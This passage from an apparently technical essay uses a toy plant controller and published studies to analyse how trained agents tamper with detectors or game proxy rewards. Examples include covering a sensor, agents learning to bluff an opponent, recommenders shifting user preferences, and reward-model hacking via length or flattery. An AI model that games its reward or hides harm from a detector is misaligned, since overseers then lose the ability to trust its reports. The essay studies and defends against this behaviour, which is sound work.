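Q-learning estimates a value for each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came with approval feedback and its short horizon, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. These results are averages over only two training runs. The approval also came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test how well people could score actions that the agent never takes.

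### Why the policy acted

An agent may have an incentive to control the sensor and still reduce its sensitivity for another reason. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a test for the reason. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

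We can use this test to compare a controller that covers the sensor to protect it from rain with one that covers it to lower the reading. Suppose a controller loses 1 point for the effort of fitting the cover, pipe A leaks 10 litres, and the cover reduces s from 1 to 0.2. The first controller gets 5 points if the sensor stays dry, whatever the reading. The second loses a point for each litre on the reading, whether or not the sensor stays dry. A third is scored on both. The table gives the value of leaving the sensor uncovered when different outcomes are guaranteed.

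| Guaranteed without the cover | Rain only | Reading only | Both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Sensor stays dry | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Sensitivity is 0.2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Both | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| *Value of using the cover* | *4* | *−3* | *2* |

A guarantee that the sensor stays dry makes the cover unnecessary for the rain-only controller, but a guarantee of low sensitivity does not. This controller therefore intends to keep the sensor dry, and the loss of sensitivity is a side effect. The reverse is true of the reading-only controller. For the controller with both aims, only the two guarantees together make the cover unnecessary, so it intends both outcomes.

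The third case is the most relevant to training, where the penalty is part of the objective. Making dryness more valuable wouldn't turn the loss of sensitivity into a side effect. Even if the sensor were certain to stay dry, this controller would still spend 1 point of effort to take 8 litres off the reading. Dryness would be a sufficient reason on its own only if the cover took at least 8 points of effort.

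The test also distinguishes between two controllers that leave the silt in place. If flushing the sensor deducts 1 point, a controller whose objective counts only effort intends only to save that point. If its objective also counts the reading, it also intends to keep the sensitivity low.

In the formal version, π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative, and Y is a set of variables. Leaving chance aside, the agent intends the outcomes of Y if

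$$E_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \leq E_{\hat{\pi}}[\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi}}]$$

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. The right-hand side is the value of the alternative with Y held at the values it would have under π. The full definition can hold an outcome fixed in some random circumstances and not in others.

Ward and colleagues built this on an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), which they think gives the wrong answer when the best outcome is outside the agent's control. Their example is a recommender whose goal is to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends only this outcome, although it can't put anyone to sleep. Under the new definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome according to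 its own model of the world.

An intended outcome must lie on a directed path from the decision to utility, which is the same graphical condition as for an instrumental control incentive. But intention depends on the policy as well as the objective, so it can distinguish policies that have the same incentive. If the controller's utility depends only on the reading and we compare each policy with the baseline, Repair intends only the smaller leak, Cover intends only the lower sensitivity, and Mixed intends both. Reroute intends less water from pipe A and intends nothing about the sensor.

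### Inferring intention from behaviour

These calculations require the agent's utilities and beliefs, which nobody can read directly off a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the test, which checks whether the agent changes its policy when an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. For the plant, an experimenter could fix the sensitivity at 0.2 in advance, make sure the controllers can take this into account, and see which of them still fits the cover.

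Ward and colleagues apply the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained with the coin always at the far right. When other researchers placed the coin directly in front of that agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

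They also tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that the first answer was intended to get the user medical help. In a game where the model had to make the user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept trying if the user said "apple" instead.

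Another exchange shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user repeated the request and added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence also named the explosive. The model may not have recognised the instructions the first time, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. An experimenter who tells a controller that the sensor is already covered could be misled in the same way, since the message may also reveal that somebody is checking for covers.

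### Would retraining change the policy?

Many trained policies are frozen when training ends and can't adapt to a new guarantee. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) asks how the policy would have turned out if the world had worked differently during training. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat alone isn't one either, because it doesn't adapt if somebody converts its heater into a cooler. But designers who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning process is an agent, while the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

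To represent this, they give each variable in a causal model a *mechanism node*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism node of a decision is the policy. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If somebody changes this to 10% and the mouse has time to learn, it will start going left. An arrow therefore runs to the mouse's policy from the mechanism node for whether the mouse finds the cheese. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, changes an ordinary variable but not the policy.

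A policy is adapted to the detector, in this sense, if retraining with a changed detector would produce a different policy. Suppose the plant's designers install a sensor that works equally well under a cover, so that s is always 1. A controller that had learned to cover the sensor to lower its reading would learn something else after retraining. A controller that covers the sensor to protect it from rain would learn the same policy again, as would one that repairs the pipe.

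The result depends on which change is made, however. The new sensor gives Reroute no reason to change either, but a second sensor on pipe B would. And if the designers moved the only sensor from pipe A to pipe B, even an honest controller would have no reason to keep repairing pipe A. Every policy that learned from a detector is adapted to it in some way. To find tampering, an experimenter has to block the detector path without disturbing the harm path, which is harder in a real training run than in the plant. When the two policies score equally, retraining might also replace Repair with Reroute by chance. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents always break ties in the same way.

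Mechanism nodes also reveal a weakness in incentive analysis. For the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, the ordinary diagram has no path to utility through the user's changed opinions. But suppose the designers trained the click predictor on past users whose opinions had already shifted in response to posts. If those users had reacted differently, the predictor would be different, and so would the policy trained on it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing users in a goal-directed way despite the missing path. They trust the graphical criterion only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. Refitting a harm detector on the policy's outputs would violate that condition.

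The results also depend on which parts of a system the modeller treats as agents. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts their rewards. If the diagram marks only the critic as an agent, there appears to be no incentive to influence the reward, although the whole system is trying to influence it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. Someone can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and their algorithm finds an agent in one drawing but not in the other. This problem is less serious for the detector if the experimenter specifies in advance which parts of the sensor will change and lets the whole training process respond.

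### Trained policies and accidental tampering

The incentive view describes optimal policies, but training may not produce one. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. Uesato and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm can also change what an agent learns from the same feedback. Their decoupled Q-learning method corrects for updating some actions more often than others. The agent tampered in 12% of episodes with this correction and 19% without it. They argue that a feedback function alone doesn't determine what a learning algorithm optimises, so they instead analyse how each algorithm changes the policy.

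An incentive to tamper is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for tampering. The incentive is still worth removing, because a more capable system may find an opportunity that a weaker one missed. But designers still need to check the sensor after removing it.

The agent that received its true rewards directly had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, yet it disturbed them enough to count as tampering in 6% of episodes. Similarly, when the controller covers the sensor to keep out rain, the reading is 2 while 10 litres escape, the same as if it had meant to hide the leak. An operator who relies on that reading will leave the pipe unrepaired in both cases. The controller's intention matters more when somebody has to correct its behaviour. A cover that keeps out rain without reducing the sensor's sensitivity would remove this controller's reason to interfere, but a controller that aims to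 lower the reading would still have one.

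## Measuring how much of the penalty drop runs through the harm

The Mixed policy fails the inspector's test, and its controller intends to weaken the sensor, but neither result reflects that the policy also halves the leak. We can instead treat tampering as a matter of degree and calculate what share of the fall in the reading came through the harm path and what share through the detector path.

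Medical researchers worked on this problem first. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalised it in 1992. For example, we might want to know what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks doesn't involve high blood pressure. Robins and Greenland called this part the *pure direct effect*. Pearl adopted their definition and renamed it the *natural direct effect*.

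### Natural direct and indirect effects

Let x* be the baseline and x the policy we are examining. The total effect of the policy on the reading is $M_x - M_{x^*}$, which for Mixed is 2 − 10 = −8.

To separate the two paths, we take the sensitivity s as the intermediate variable. The natural direct effect is the change in the reading if the controller switches to x but s keeps its baseline value:

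$$NDE(x, x^*) = M_{x,\,s_{x^*}} - M_{x^*}$$

The *natural indirect effect* is the change if the controller stays at the baseline but s takes the value it would have had under x:

$$NIE(x, x^*) = M_{x^*,\,s_x} - M_{x^*}$$

When chance is involved, we average both effects over the possible situations. The direct effect includes every path that avoids s. The plant has only one such path, which runs through the leak from pipe A, so here the direct effect is the contribution of the harm path and the indirect effect is the contribution of the detector path.

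Pearl contrasts these with *controlled* direct effects, for which the experimenter holds the intermediate variable at a chosen level under both policies. The two can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when she is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has a controlled direct effect if we fix her aspirin at some dose above zero, but its natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug she takes no aspirin. In the plant, the controlled direct effect of Mixed is −5 with s fixed at 1 and −2 with s fixed at 0.4, because the weakened sensor registers only two fifths of the litres saved.

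Controlled effects help predict what would happen if we set variables to chosen values. We need natural effects to explain a drop in the penalty that has already happened, because they use the values the variables would actually have taken. The indirect effect also has no controlled version, since holding variables constant cannot block the direct path.

### Dividing the fall

For each policy, the table shows how much the reading would fall if only the leak from pipe A changed, if only the sensitivity changed, and if both changed.

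| Policy | Leak only | Sensitivity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Cover | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Mixed | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Reroute | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The whole fall in the reading runs through the leak under Repair and through the sensor under Cover. Reroute has the same figures as Repair because the method divides up the fall in the reading, not the fall in the harm.

Under Mixed, halving the leak with the sensor at baseline would lower the reading from 10 to 5, and weakening the sensor with the leak at baseline would lower it from 10 to 4. These falls of 5 and 6 add to 11, but the reading fell by only 8. The difference of 3 is an *interaction*. The weakened sensor would have missed 3 of the 5 litres that no longer escape, so either change alone would have removed those 3 litres from the reading.

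VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, reports this overlap separately, as a mediated interactive effect alongside the direct and indirect ones. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it as a counterfactual formula, which in the plant's notation is

$$M_x - M_{x^*,\,s_x} - M_{x,\,s_{x^*}} + M_{x^*} = 2 - 4 - 5 + 10 = 3.$$

The total effect of −8 is then the sum of −5, −6 and +3. The interaction is not zero because the plant's sensor multiplies the leak by s. In a linear model it would be zero, and the two natural effects would add up to the total.

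To get shares that add up to 8, we have to assign the interaction to one path or divide it between them. If we change the leak first, the reading falls by 5, and the weaker sensor then takes off another 3. If we change the sensor first, it falls by 6 and the smaller leak takes off another 2. The harm path therefore accounts for 62.5% of the fall in one order and 25% in the other. Pearl proves the general relation behind both sums:

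$$TE(x,x^*) = NDE(x,x^*) - NIE(x^*,x) = NIE(x,x^*) - NDE(x^*,x)$$

TE is the total effect, and swapping x and x* means measuring an effect of changing from the new policy back to the baseline. For Mixed, the two expressions are −5 − 3 and −6 − 2.

The order can matter even more. Suppose a controller seals pipe A and disables the sensor with the blackout cover. Either step alone would take the reading from 10 to 0, so we credit the whole drop to whichever step we count first.

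The reverse can happen with a yes-or-no alarm. Suppose the plant charges a penalty of 1 on any day when the reading exceeds 3. Halving the leak alone leaves the reading at 5, and partly covering the sensor alone leaves it at 4, so neither would avoid the penalty. Together they lower the reading to 2, which removes the penalty, although both natural effects on the penalty are zero. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example of the same pattern, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them, but neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone.

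### Choosing a convention

"The share due to tampering" therefore has no definite value until we adopt a convention. We could average the two orders, which under Mixed assigns 3.5 litres to the harm path and 4.5 to the detector path. We could also use ratios, which Pearl mentions as an alternative to differences. Mixed multiplies the leak by 0.5 and the sensitivity by 0.4, so the reading falls to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of its old value in either order. On a logarithmic scale, the harm path then accounts for 43% of the fall. Ratios give the same split in either order only because the sensor multiplies the leak. If somebody instead winds the meter back by a fixed number of litres, only differences do.

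An inspector has good reason to change the leak first and keep the sensor at its baseline. With s at 1, the meter shows the true number of litres, so the 5 litres assigned to the harm path are the actual reduction in the leak from pipe A. The remaining 3 litres are the difference between the final leak of 5 litres and the meter reading of 2. The other order suits someone who wants to know how much the controller would have gained from the cover alone, and how much the repair then added.

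Litres are also safer to report than percentages, because the two paths can have opposite effects. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which can themselves cause clots. Suppose the plant's controller lets the leak from pipe A double to 20 litres and covers the sensor so that s drops to 0.1. The reading is 2, as before. With the leak changed first, the reading rises by 10 litres and then falls by 18, so the harm path's "share" of the net 8-litre fall is −125%. The figures in litres are easier to understand, since they show that the harm got worse and the cover hid the increase.

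### Path-specific effects as a training objective

Direct and indirect effects are special cases of what Pearl calls path-specific effects. To calculate one, we choose the arrows along which the effect may travel. For every other arrow, we fix the input it supplies to the next variable's function at the value that input would have under the baseline. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the policy in this modified model. To keep only the harm path in the plant, we replace s with 1 in the equation for the reading, so that M = 1 × A.

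*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses such effects to train agents as well as to examine them. It divides the environment's state into a robust part and a *delicate* part. State is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do damage, as with a user's political beliefs. A detector is delicate for a more mechanical reason. Designers could specify a penalty for changing it, but the changed detector might no longer impose that penalty.

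A *path-specific objective* rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. Let a be the action, ā a default action, π the policy the agent will follow afterwards, and Z the delicate state. Apart from a constant, the objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the utility of taking a if the delicate state developed as it would have after ā. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z, because its actions cannot change the values of Z used in its score.

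Someone has to supply those values, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods:

- A *policy baseline* simulates how the delicate state would develop if a trusted policy were in control.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state normally changes by itself.
- A *fixed state* assumes that it stays as it is, or as it was at the start.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. All three must avoid using anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive returns.

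Several other designs have the same structure. Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own. *Human Control* (2023) applies the idea to an agent that people may want to shut down. Under "causal indifference", the agent prepares both for receiving a shutdown instruction and for not receiving one, but plans as though its actions could not change the probability of either.

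*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes paths that run through later time steps. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has control incentives on all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent has them only on the state and rewards that immediately follow its action, including an overseer's approval. In the plant, this would remove the reward for fitting a cover that starts to lower the reading tomorrow, but not for fitting one that lowers it today.

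### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first test their objective in a small game. An agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route along a river, and the other route is slow. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, game ends | Reward 1, game ends |
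| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its actions as though the person will stay on the path, so barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1. The designers' reward function did not penalize barging. If we deduct 11 points for it, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

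A third agent has the path-specific objective but acts at random a tenth of the time. If it accidentally pushes the person in, it then deliberately takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this behavior desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes without having a reason to cause them.

The second experiment uses Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network chooses articles for a sample of users and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users become slightly more interested in the topics the network shows them. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones, which favours networks that make their users more predictable.

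Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, since they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They calculate the scores for this selection step with users' preferences set to a baseline. Over 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced preference drift, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The networks predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate.

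Preferences still drifted. In this simulation, showing users an article makes them like it more, so even a network that recommended at random caused some drift. An accurate network caused more because it kept showing users the same topics.

### The plant with the sensor held at its baseline

In the plant, the default action is to leave everything alone, which keeps s at 1. The path-specific penalty is therefore the reading the sensor would have given if nobody had touched it.

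| Policy | Actual reading | Penalty with s held at 1 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cover | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reroute | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Cover no longer improves on the baseline penalty of 10, and Mixed is credited only for the half of the leak it stopped. Reroute still ties with Repair because Reroute never used the detector path.

The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose silt has already lowered s to 0.2, and the designers use the sensor's current state as the fixed state. The controller's penalty for the leak is then 2 points if it does nothing and 0.4 if it repairs the pipe. If the repair takes 3 points of effort, the controller will leave the leak alone. Using the current state provides the adaptability that Farquhar and colleagues valued in the ice-cream game, but here it lets the controller ignore a large leak because the sensor has failed.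 Holding s at its original value of 1 avoids the problem.

A more serious practical difficulty is that the designers must know pipe A is leaking 10 litres to give the controller a 10-point penalty for Cover, but the covered sensor shows only 2. They could get the figure from a simulator, or measure s separately and divide the reading by it. But if they could measure the leak itself every day, they could base the penalty on that measurement and would not need the path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues list the need to at least partly observe the delicate state among the obstacles to using their method.

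Freezing the detector's software doesn't solve this either. A lie detector's sensitivity can fall even when its weights are fixed, because it may catch most of a model's old lies but few of its new ones.

### What experiments can identify

So far we have known the plant's equations. An inspector who doesn't know them has to estimate path effects from data. If nothing else influences both the sensitivity and the reading, and the choice of policy is not itself tied to other causes of either, Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect is

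$$NDE(x,x^*) = \sum_z \big(E[M \mid x, z] - E[M \mid x^*, z]\big)\,P(z \mid x^*).$$

She compares the two policies at each level z of the sensitivity, then weights the differences by how often each level occurs at baseline. The records may not allow this comparison. In the plant, s is always 1 at baseline and always 0.4 under Mixed, so the two policies never appear at the same level, and she would have to set the sensitivity herself to compare them.

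Even with a full range of data, the formula assumes that the sensitivity under one policy is independent of the reading under another, once we allow for any common causes. These two situations never occur together. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes Pearl's assumptions as stronger than those Robins worked with. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of direct and indirect effects that avoids such cross-world comparisons, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. An engineer could run a simple trial of this kind by testing the two halves of Mixed separately. The reading would be 5 with the leak halved and the sensor clean, and 4 with the leak at 10 litres and the sensor partly covered. Separating a trained network's policy into two such halves would be much harder.

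Some path-specific effects can't be identified by any experiment. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) explains why, using the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In the paper's model, the drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. The drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival directly. Suppose we want the effect of the drug on survival if each patient took only the antibiotics she would have taken without the drug. Her survival would have to depend on the pneumonia she has on the drug, while her antibiotics depended on the pneumonia she would have had without it.

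Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, because it behaves along one path as if the patient had taken the drug and along another as if she had not. They prove that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if such a variable exists. If there is none, and no variables share a hidden cause, experiments can identify the effect.

Suppose a trial finds pneumonia in one third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated ones. The drug may cause pneumonia in one third of patients and make no difference to the others, or it may cause pneumonia in two thirds and prevent it in the remaining third. Both possibilities fit the trial. But the share of patients who have pneumonia because of the drug, and would go without antibiotics for it in our imagined case, is one third in the first population and two thirds in the second. Avin and colleagues prove their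 theorem with a pair of models like these, which predict the same results for every possible experiment.

In the plant, this problem doesn't arise within a single day, because no intermediate variable lies on both paths. But suppose water from today's leak widens the hole overnight and also leaves silt on the sensor. Today's leak is then a recanting witness, because measuring tomorrow's harm path alone would require the hole as today's actual leak leaves it and the sensor as the baseline leak would have left it.

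Farquhar and colleagues face the same problem because the robust state at one step can affect the delicate state at the next. They conclude that experiments alone can identify their path effects only over a single time step. Simulators are an exception, because designers can rerun the same situation with the same random numbers and a different action. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are another.

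An inaccurate estimate of the baseline doesn't restore the incentive to tamper, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose the designers mistakenly hold s at 0.8. The penalty is then 8 points for Cover and 1.6 for Repair, so repairing the pipe is still better and covering the sensor still gains nothing. The penalties don't match the true number of litres, which could matter if repairs are expensive.

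### Side effects and useful influence

Removing the incentive to influence the sensor doesn't protect the sensor from accidents. Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only if the state is stable. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove stability, but a single example can disprove it, as the recommendation simulation does.

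The plant could also lack stability. Suppose the easiest way to mend pipe A is to spray it with foam that clogs the sensor. With s held at 1, the controller gets full credit for the repair and loses none for the clogging. The repair does reduce today's leak, but the clogged sensor won't detect the next one.

Blocking a path also blocks any good influence along it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, show this with two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time either defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learns to defend even when it is weak, so that the opponent will believe it is strong. When the researchers removed the path from its choice to the opponent's decision during training, the agent learned the honest policy of defending when strong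 and retreating when weak.

In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a report to another player, who bets on the number. The agent earns a reward when the bet is correct, but a tenth of the time it can earn more by misleading the other player. The path-specific agent learned nothing in this game, because it could earn a reward only by influencing the bet. Sahbane and colleagues also trained an agent with a *shield*, which tests each candidate policy for deception during training and keeps only those that pass. That agent learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield needs a safe policy to start from, and it checked every possible situation, which would be impractical in a large environment.

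The same difficulty would arise if the detector were a human rater. If designers blocked every effect on the rater's judgement, they would remove the reward for misleading the rater, but also the reward for an explanation that helps the rater find a mistake.

### Irrelevant features as a path to reward

A policy can also lower its penalty along a causal path that includes neither the harm nor the detector's sensitivity. Suppose condensation adds 3 litres to the plant's reading regardless of the size of the leak, and the controller dries the room. The reading falls by 3 litres, while the leak and the sensitivity s stay the same. This is gaming, because the controller exploits an error the sensor already had.

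Researchers have recently used this kind of path to describe *reward models*, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models' scores as rewards when they train language models. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a causal graph in which a prompt and an answer have two sets of features: causal features, which contain what matters for the true reward, and irrelevant features, which include length and flattery. Both sets have arrows into the predicted reward, and Yang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to the arrow from the irrelevant set.

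Their remedy is to cut that arrow inside the reward model. An encoder splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, and the reward depends only on the first. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. A third component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.

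Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models and better language models after training, on both mathematics and dialogue. Their reward models were also less sensitive to length and flattery. These results support the method for the two features they tested, but the training data contain only people's choices. If raters in those data tend to prefer long answers, length helps predict their choices, and the training objective alone doesn't clearly favor putting length in the irrelevant part. The causal labels in the graph don't guarantee that the encoder will divide the information as the designers intended.

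Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the desired path instead. In their graph, an answer depends on the intention behind the prompt and on "artifacts" unrelated to that intention, such as a wordy style. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's representation from an answer, on the theory that an answer addressing the prompt should contain enough information to recover it. They then adjust the reward model's training to favour answers with a small reconstruction error.

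The decoder ranked an original answer above a restyled version of it in up to 87.7% of cases. It did no better than chance at telling answers people had preferred from ones they had rejected. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that it measures something different from human preference. Adding its signal to reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 83.22% to 86.83%.

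On safety questions, however, the decoder can treat a refusal to answer a harmful request as off-topic and a dangerous answer as relevant. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the answer that people preferred has a much larger reconstruction error than the one they rejected.

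## Judging by whether the reading still tracks the harm

An operator who sees a reading of 2 mostly wants to know whether about 2 litres are escaping. On the tracking view, a penalty has worked if a low reading still means little harm under the trained policy, and has failed otherwise, regardless of what made the reading low. To check, she collects the water that escapes from every pipe and compares the total with the reading.

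This check avoids many of the other views' difficulties. The operator doesn't need a causal graph, the controller's beliefs, or a rule for dividing an interaction between two paths. She also doesn't have to decide whether a controller that never flushes its sensor has "influenced" it, because a meter that reads 2 litres when the bucket holds 10 is a problem either way. Most importantly, the check catches Reroute, which passes the intended-range test and gets the same figures as Repair under the path method, even though 10 litres still escape.

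### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by what happens to the true goal. Training uses a *proxy reward* R̃, while the designers care about a *true reward* R. In the plant, R̃ is −M and R is −H. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to exclude proxies that never made sense. For example, training a system on the negative of the true reward would have bad results, but it wouldn't be hacking. They also wanted a threshold, so that a mediocre result doesn't count.

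A *base policy* serves both purposes. It represents ordinary behaviour, such as human driving in a traffic simulator. Let S be a state and a an action, and let J(π, R) be the average reward of policy π, with later steps discounted. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi$ gives the discounted frequency with which π reaches each state and takes each action there. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if r is above zero and

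$$E_{\mu_{\pi_{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R(S,a)-J(\pi_{base},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\right)\left(\frac{R(S,a)-J(\pi_{base},R)}{\sigma_R}\right)\right]=r,$$

where the σ's are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{base},R).$$

The proxy is *hackable* if some optimal policy for it does this. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe hacking as a correlation that breaks down under optimisation, but their formal definition doesn't require the correlation to break down, because after training it compares only the true rewards.

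Suppose pipe A leaks 10 litres every day unless somebody intervenes. Under the base policy, a human operator repairs the pipe for the day on 50% of days, does nothing on 40%, and covers the sensor against rain on 10%. The harm averages 6 litres a day and the reading averages 5.2, with a correlation of 0.82 between them. A trained controller that always chooses Cover, or always chooses Reroute, lets 10 litres escape each day, which is more than the operator's average, so both policies count as hacking. Mixed doesn't, because it lets only 5 litres escape, even though it fails the inspector's test of the sensor. If the operator's average were 4 litres, Mixed would count as hacking too.

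Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let G be how much more true reward the new policy earns than the base policy, and G̃ how much more proxy reward, each measured in that reward's standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, we divide the new frequency of each state and action by the old one, average these ratios weighted by the new frequencies, and subtract 1. Repairing every day doubles the frequency of repairs, so χ² is 1. Covering the sensor every day multiplies the frequency of covering by 10, so χ² is 9. The theorem doesn't apply to Reroute because the operator never does it.

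| Controller's policy | χ² | Change in reading | Worst change in harm the bound allows | Actual change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair every day | 1 | −3.2 | −1.2 | −4 |
| Cover every day | 9 | −3.2 | +4.5 | +4 |
| Repair five days in six, otherwise cover | 0.67 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Reroute every day | – | −3.2 | no bound | +4 |

The bound separates Repair from Cover without a causal graph, using only how often the operator did each. It also suggests a training objective that adds a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². In the plant, the best policy under this objective repairs on five days in six. It reduces the average harm from 6 litres to 3.3 but covers the sensor more often than the operator did. Repair and Cover give the same reading, so the objective favours keeping them in the operator's proportions of five to one.

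Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four realistic settings and a small gridworld. In the gridworld, a robot that is supposed to water tomatoes stands in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In one of the realistic settings, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The trained cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The robot distorts an observation and the cars exploit a poor measure, but both count as hacking because the true reward drops below that of the base policy.

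Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all five settings. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, the true reward fell from −72,600 to −599,000. With the χ² penalty it rose to −47,600, and a penalty of this kind also beat the base policy in the other four. But these results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one requires measuring the true reward.

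How badly a proxy fails also depends on the size of its rare errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish optimisation that becomes useless for the true goal from optimisation that harms it. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between goal and measure, with long tails favouring the harmful kind. A good correlation in ordinary conditions may therefore be little evidence about the extreme cases that training selects for.

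### Measurement tampering

Often nobody can observe the true outcome in the cases that matter most. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a language model could help recover that outcome. It defines measurement tampering as subverting several measurements of an outcome so that the outcome looks good when it isn't.

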